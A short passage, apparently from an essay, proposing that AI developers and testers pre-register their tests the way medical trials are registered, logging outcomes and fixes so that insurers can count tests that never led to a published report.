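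Medical researchers reduced a similar bias by registering trials before starting them. AI developers and testers could do the same. Each entry would give the date, the model, the kind of access and the question. Within a year, the tester would add whether they had found a serious fault, whether the developer had repaired it and who had checked. The entries could omit all technical details and still let an insurer count the tests that never led to a published report.
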